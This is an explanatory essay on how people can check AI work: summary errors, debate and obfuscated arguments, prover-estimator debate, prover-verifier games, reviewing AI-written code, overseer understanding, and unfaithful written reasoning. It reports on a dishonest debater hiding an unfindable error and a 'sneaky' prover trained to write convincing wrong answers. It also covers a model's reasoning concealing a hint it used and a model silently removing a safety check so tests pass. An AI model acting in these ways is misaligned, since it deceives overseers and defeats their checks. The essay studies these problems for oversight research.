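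In a scene in *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A person checking this summary against the same passage could easily approve it. At the next level, another person checks a new summary against a list of earlier ones, one of which mentions a proposal. If the new summary leaves the proposal out, she may even mark it down for omitting an important event.

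The final summary can also be wrong when every checker judges correctly. Suppose a wife's resentment of her husband grows over 30 chapters but shows only in one cold remark per chapter. Each remark is too minor for its chapter's summary, so each checker is right to accept a summary that omits it. The final summary then leaves out one of the book's main themes. Mystery novels cause a similar problem, because a detail in chapter 2 may not seem important until chapter 40.

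Judging the final summaries required people who had read the books, so two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated its summaries from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries scored 6 a little over 5 per cent of the time and 5 a little over 15 per cent of the time, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. The model's final summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because they contained the errors from every level.

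The levels do make some errors easier to trace. A reader who doubts the proposal can follow it from the final summary down to the original passage and see what the man said. She can't trace the missing resentment this way, because the summary doesn't mention it. Wu and colleagues thought it would help to let people consult the original text at every level, but their models could take in only a short text at once. Many current models can take in a whole novel, which may help supply the context the earlier models lacked, but the person checking the summary still hasn't read the book.

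### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

Some researchers hoped a second model could show the checker where to look. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. When they disagree about a large claim, they split it into smaller claims, choose one to dispute, and repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can settle herself. If one side's argument has a flaw, the other side should lead her to it, so she doesn't need to read the rest.

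Debate is meant for arguments that are too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of an argument that people can judge may have far more steps than the one an AI system uses, too many for even the system to produce. The judge therefore follows only one path through the argument and relies on the debaters to choose it well.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that checking an argument step by step can fail. They had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but couldn't say which step contained the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

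For example, 30,031 is 59 × 509, but suppose someone argues that it is prime because none of the 40 primes up to 173 divides it. (Checking these primes is enough because any composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is just over 173.) Of the 40 claims, only the one about 59 is false. A judge who tests five at random has only a one-in-eight chance of testing that one.

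Her opponent can know that the conclusion is false without having found the factor 59. If an odd number *p* is prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by *p* leaves remainder 1. For 30,031 the remainder is 21,335, so the number isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal a factor. With 40 claims, the judge can test them all. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has published its factors.

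Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and needs every one of them, and the judge has time to check 20. If one step is wrong, she has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. If she started out thinking the argument equally likely to be sound or to have one bad step, finding 20 good steps should raise her confidence in it only from 50 to 50.5 per cent. The debaters can't help her much, because whether or not the argument is sound, one will say there is probably a mistake somewhere and the other will say there probably isn't.

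Barnes and Christiano describe how people made such arguments. The debater chooses a smaller claim that would support his answer, that sounds like something an honest person would say, and that has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He then defends that claim in the same way, without needing to know whether it is false. After many rounds, he is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

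They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if checking random steps would probably expose a failure. This is true if the argument is short, or if it has enough independent support that only a large number of errors could overturn it. For example, if 100 of 1,000 steps would have to be bad for the conclusion to be false, 20 random checks would find at least one bad step about 88 per cent of the time.

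### A debate in which nobody has to find the error

As AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains the problem, a dishonest debater can use little computing power to set a task that an honest opponent cannot feasibly solve. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed new rules, called *prover-estimator debate*, that are meant to remove this advantage:

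1. The prover divides her claim into smaller claims that would together establish it.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of them and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
4. They do the same with the claim she picked, until they reach one that a person can judge.

Suppose one step in 1,000 of the prover's argument is bad, and neither side can find it. The estimator gives every step a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. If the prover always replies "too low", she will be right 999 times in 1,000, but each time the estimate is too low by only 0.001. When she picks the bad step, the estimate is too high by 0.999. If the score depends on the size of the error, her gains and losses cancel exactly, so she gains no advantage over the estimator even though he hasn't found the bad step.

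The proposal includes a proof that an honest debater can win using about as much computing power as a dishonest one. The proof assumes that people can judge the smallest claims reliably and that training produces debaters that play the game well. Its most demanding assumption is that a true answer has a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly.

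Many sound arguments are not stable. If an argument has 1,000 true steps and its conclusion needs every one, estimating each step at 99.9 per cent gives the whole argument only a 37 per cent chance. Each estimate is too low, but an honest prover could need more checking than is feasible to show that 99.9 should be 100. The new rules therefore protect the judge from a bad argument but also reject some good ones. It is still unclear how many of the questions people care about have stable arguments.

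### Training a model to write answers that people can check

Developers can also try to make a model's answers easier to check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with school mathematics problems. They first trained a strong model only to get correct answers. Its accuracy improved, but its solutions became harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging solutions from before the training.

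The team then tried a "prover-verifier game." They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, played two roles. The "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. The team retrained the verifier after each round so that it would learn from the incorrect solutions it had accepted.

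As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the training used only the small model's judgements. A solution that is clear enough for a weak model apparently tends to be clear enough for a person in a hurry. But the helpful prover's gain in clarity came with a smaller gain in accuracy, only about half that of the model trained for correctness alone.

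Whether the lower accuracy is acceptable depends on who checks the answers. If a program can test every answer, the more accurate model is the better choice. If a person has to decide which answers to use, a less accurate model may leave her with fewer mistakes, because she will reject more of the wrong answers.

People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, so the same process that taught a model to write clearly also taught it to write convincing errors. The method also needs problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody could label the wrong solutions for the verifier. It has not yet been shown to teach a model to write a checkable legal analysis, for example.

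### Reviewing a program that somebody else wrote

Programmers have long checked one another's work step by step. A colleague usually reads and comments on each change before it goes into a shared program. In a 2013 study at Microsoft, Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird watched developers review code, interviewed and surveyed them, and classified hundreds of their comments. Developers and managers said the main purpose of review was finding defects, but the comments dealt with defects less often than they expected. Reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change and the code around it.

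A reviewer can do a step check, such as finding a badly chosen name or an untidy loop, without knowing the surrounding code. To do a whole check, such as seeing that a change will break something elsewhere, she has to know what the rest of the program expects. The tools that Bacchelli and Bird examined gave little help with whole checks.

The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that AI makes this difficulty worse. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code has to understand it first, or her change probably won't work. When a model writes the change and it passes the automatic tests, the reviewer's understanding isn't tested in this way. She can approve the change while wrongly believing that she understands it, and the illusion of explanatory depth makes that belief more likely.

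Suppose somebody asks a model to speed up a program that sends out invoices. The model removes a slow check for duplicate invoices, and the program now runs twice as fast. All the tests pass because none includes a duplicate. The reviewer sees a short, tidy change, and to object she has to think of the check that is no longer there. Spinellis cites research showing that people who rely on automatic advice accept wrong suggestions and overlook problems that the system didn't mention.

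He also thinks faults in AI-written code are harder to spot because models generate the most probable text, so even their mistakes look right. That account is too simple for current models, which developers also train on whether their code works. But this further training may also make faults harder to spot, because it rewards code that passes the tests whether or not a reviewer can follow it. Kirchner's team found that training of this kind made mathematical solutions harder to judge.

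Spinellis offers an argument without an experiment, and his advice to be more vigilant is hard to follow for long. A reviewer can partly replace the missing test of her understanding by making predictions. Before reading the change, she writes down which parts of the program it should affect. After reading it, she predicts what the program will do in a case the tests don't cover, such as two invoices with the same number, and then runs that case. If her prediction is wrong, she has misunderstood the program, even if the change is harmless.

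### How much an overseer has to understand

If people stop doing a task themselves, they may also lose the ability to check it. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that nobody should hold responsibility for an AI system's work without a minimum understanding of the task, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It has three parts:

- *Verification* means being able to find unsupported steps and contradictions in an answer that reads well.
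- *Reconstruction* means being able to rebuild the reasoning without the system's help when something goes wrong.
- *Boundary awareness* means recognising when evidence is missing or the risk is too high to continue.

In their view, strength in one part can't make up for weakness in another. A doctor who can rebuild a diagnosis but never notices when to stop and ask for help is still below the threshold.

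Under this proposal, organisations would test these abilities with the AI system switched off. A software engineer might have to find a fault planted in a program and explain the program's assumptions, and a doctor might have to review patient records containing planted errors. If people fail, the organisation would change how they work with the system, give them a smaller role, or make somebody else responsible.

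Lin and colleagues respond to the objection that better AI will make human understanding unnecessary. They argue that rare failures are harder to prepare for, because a person who almost never sees an error gets no practice at finding one. This is plausible and supports giving people practice, but it doesn't show that they can always keep up.

The main weakness is that nobody has measured the threshold. Lin and colleagues define it as the least understanding that meaningful oversight requires, so overseers need it by definition. The definition doesn't help an employer decide whether a particular engineer understands enough. Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold, but they report no experiment that distinguishes a sudden collapse from a gradual decline.

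Reconstruction may also be too much for one person. No individual could rebuild the classification of finite simple groups, and people will increasingly have to oversee work of that size. Lin and colleagues suggest in their plans for future research that a team might collectively have the necessary understanding.

Tests with planted errors are still worth running, because they measure what share of those errors a reviewer finds. A reviewer who finds 12 of 20 planted errors is probably missing many real ones. A reviewer who finds all 20 may still be missing real ones, because planted errors may be easier to find than the ones a model makes. The test would be better if it used errors that a model had made and earlier reviewers had missed.

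Understanding alone is also not enough. Passi and Singh list four things a person needs to oversee an AI agent: knowledge of what it can do, a clear view of what it is doing, control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. An expert with ten minutes and no record of the agent's actions can't check its work. Passi and Singh therefore hold the companies that build and use agents responsible for providing these conditions, instead of blaming the person who clicked "approve".

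### Whether the written steps produced the answer

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this text may not show a checker how the model reached its conclusion, since most of the computation takes place inside the network. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints about the answer to questions. When the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

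If a checker accepts the premises and has checked that every written step follows, through to the conclusion, she has a good reason to believe the conclusion is true, regardless of how the model found it. Euclid could have discovered his theorem in a dream and worked out the six lines afterwards, and they would prove it just as well.

But she has learned little about the model's next answer. A model might guess that revenue grew by 15 per cent because most companies in the industry grew by about that much, then write out a calculation that fits. The calculation would be correct this time but might be wrong for the next company. She can test for this by changing the $80 million in the report to $70 million and asking again. If the model still answers 15 per cent, it wasn't relying on the calculation it wrote down.

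Some sentences in an answer are claims about what happened, not steps in an argument. For example, a reader can't confirm "I ran all the tests and they passed" by reasoning about the rest of the answer. She needs a record of the test run, kept somewhere the model can't edit.
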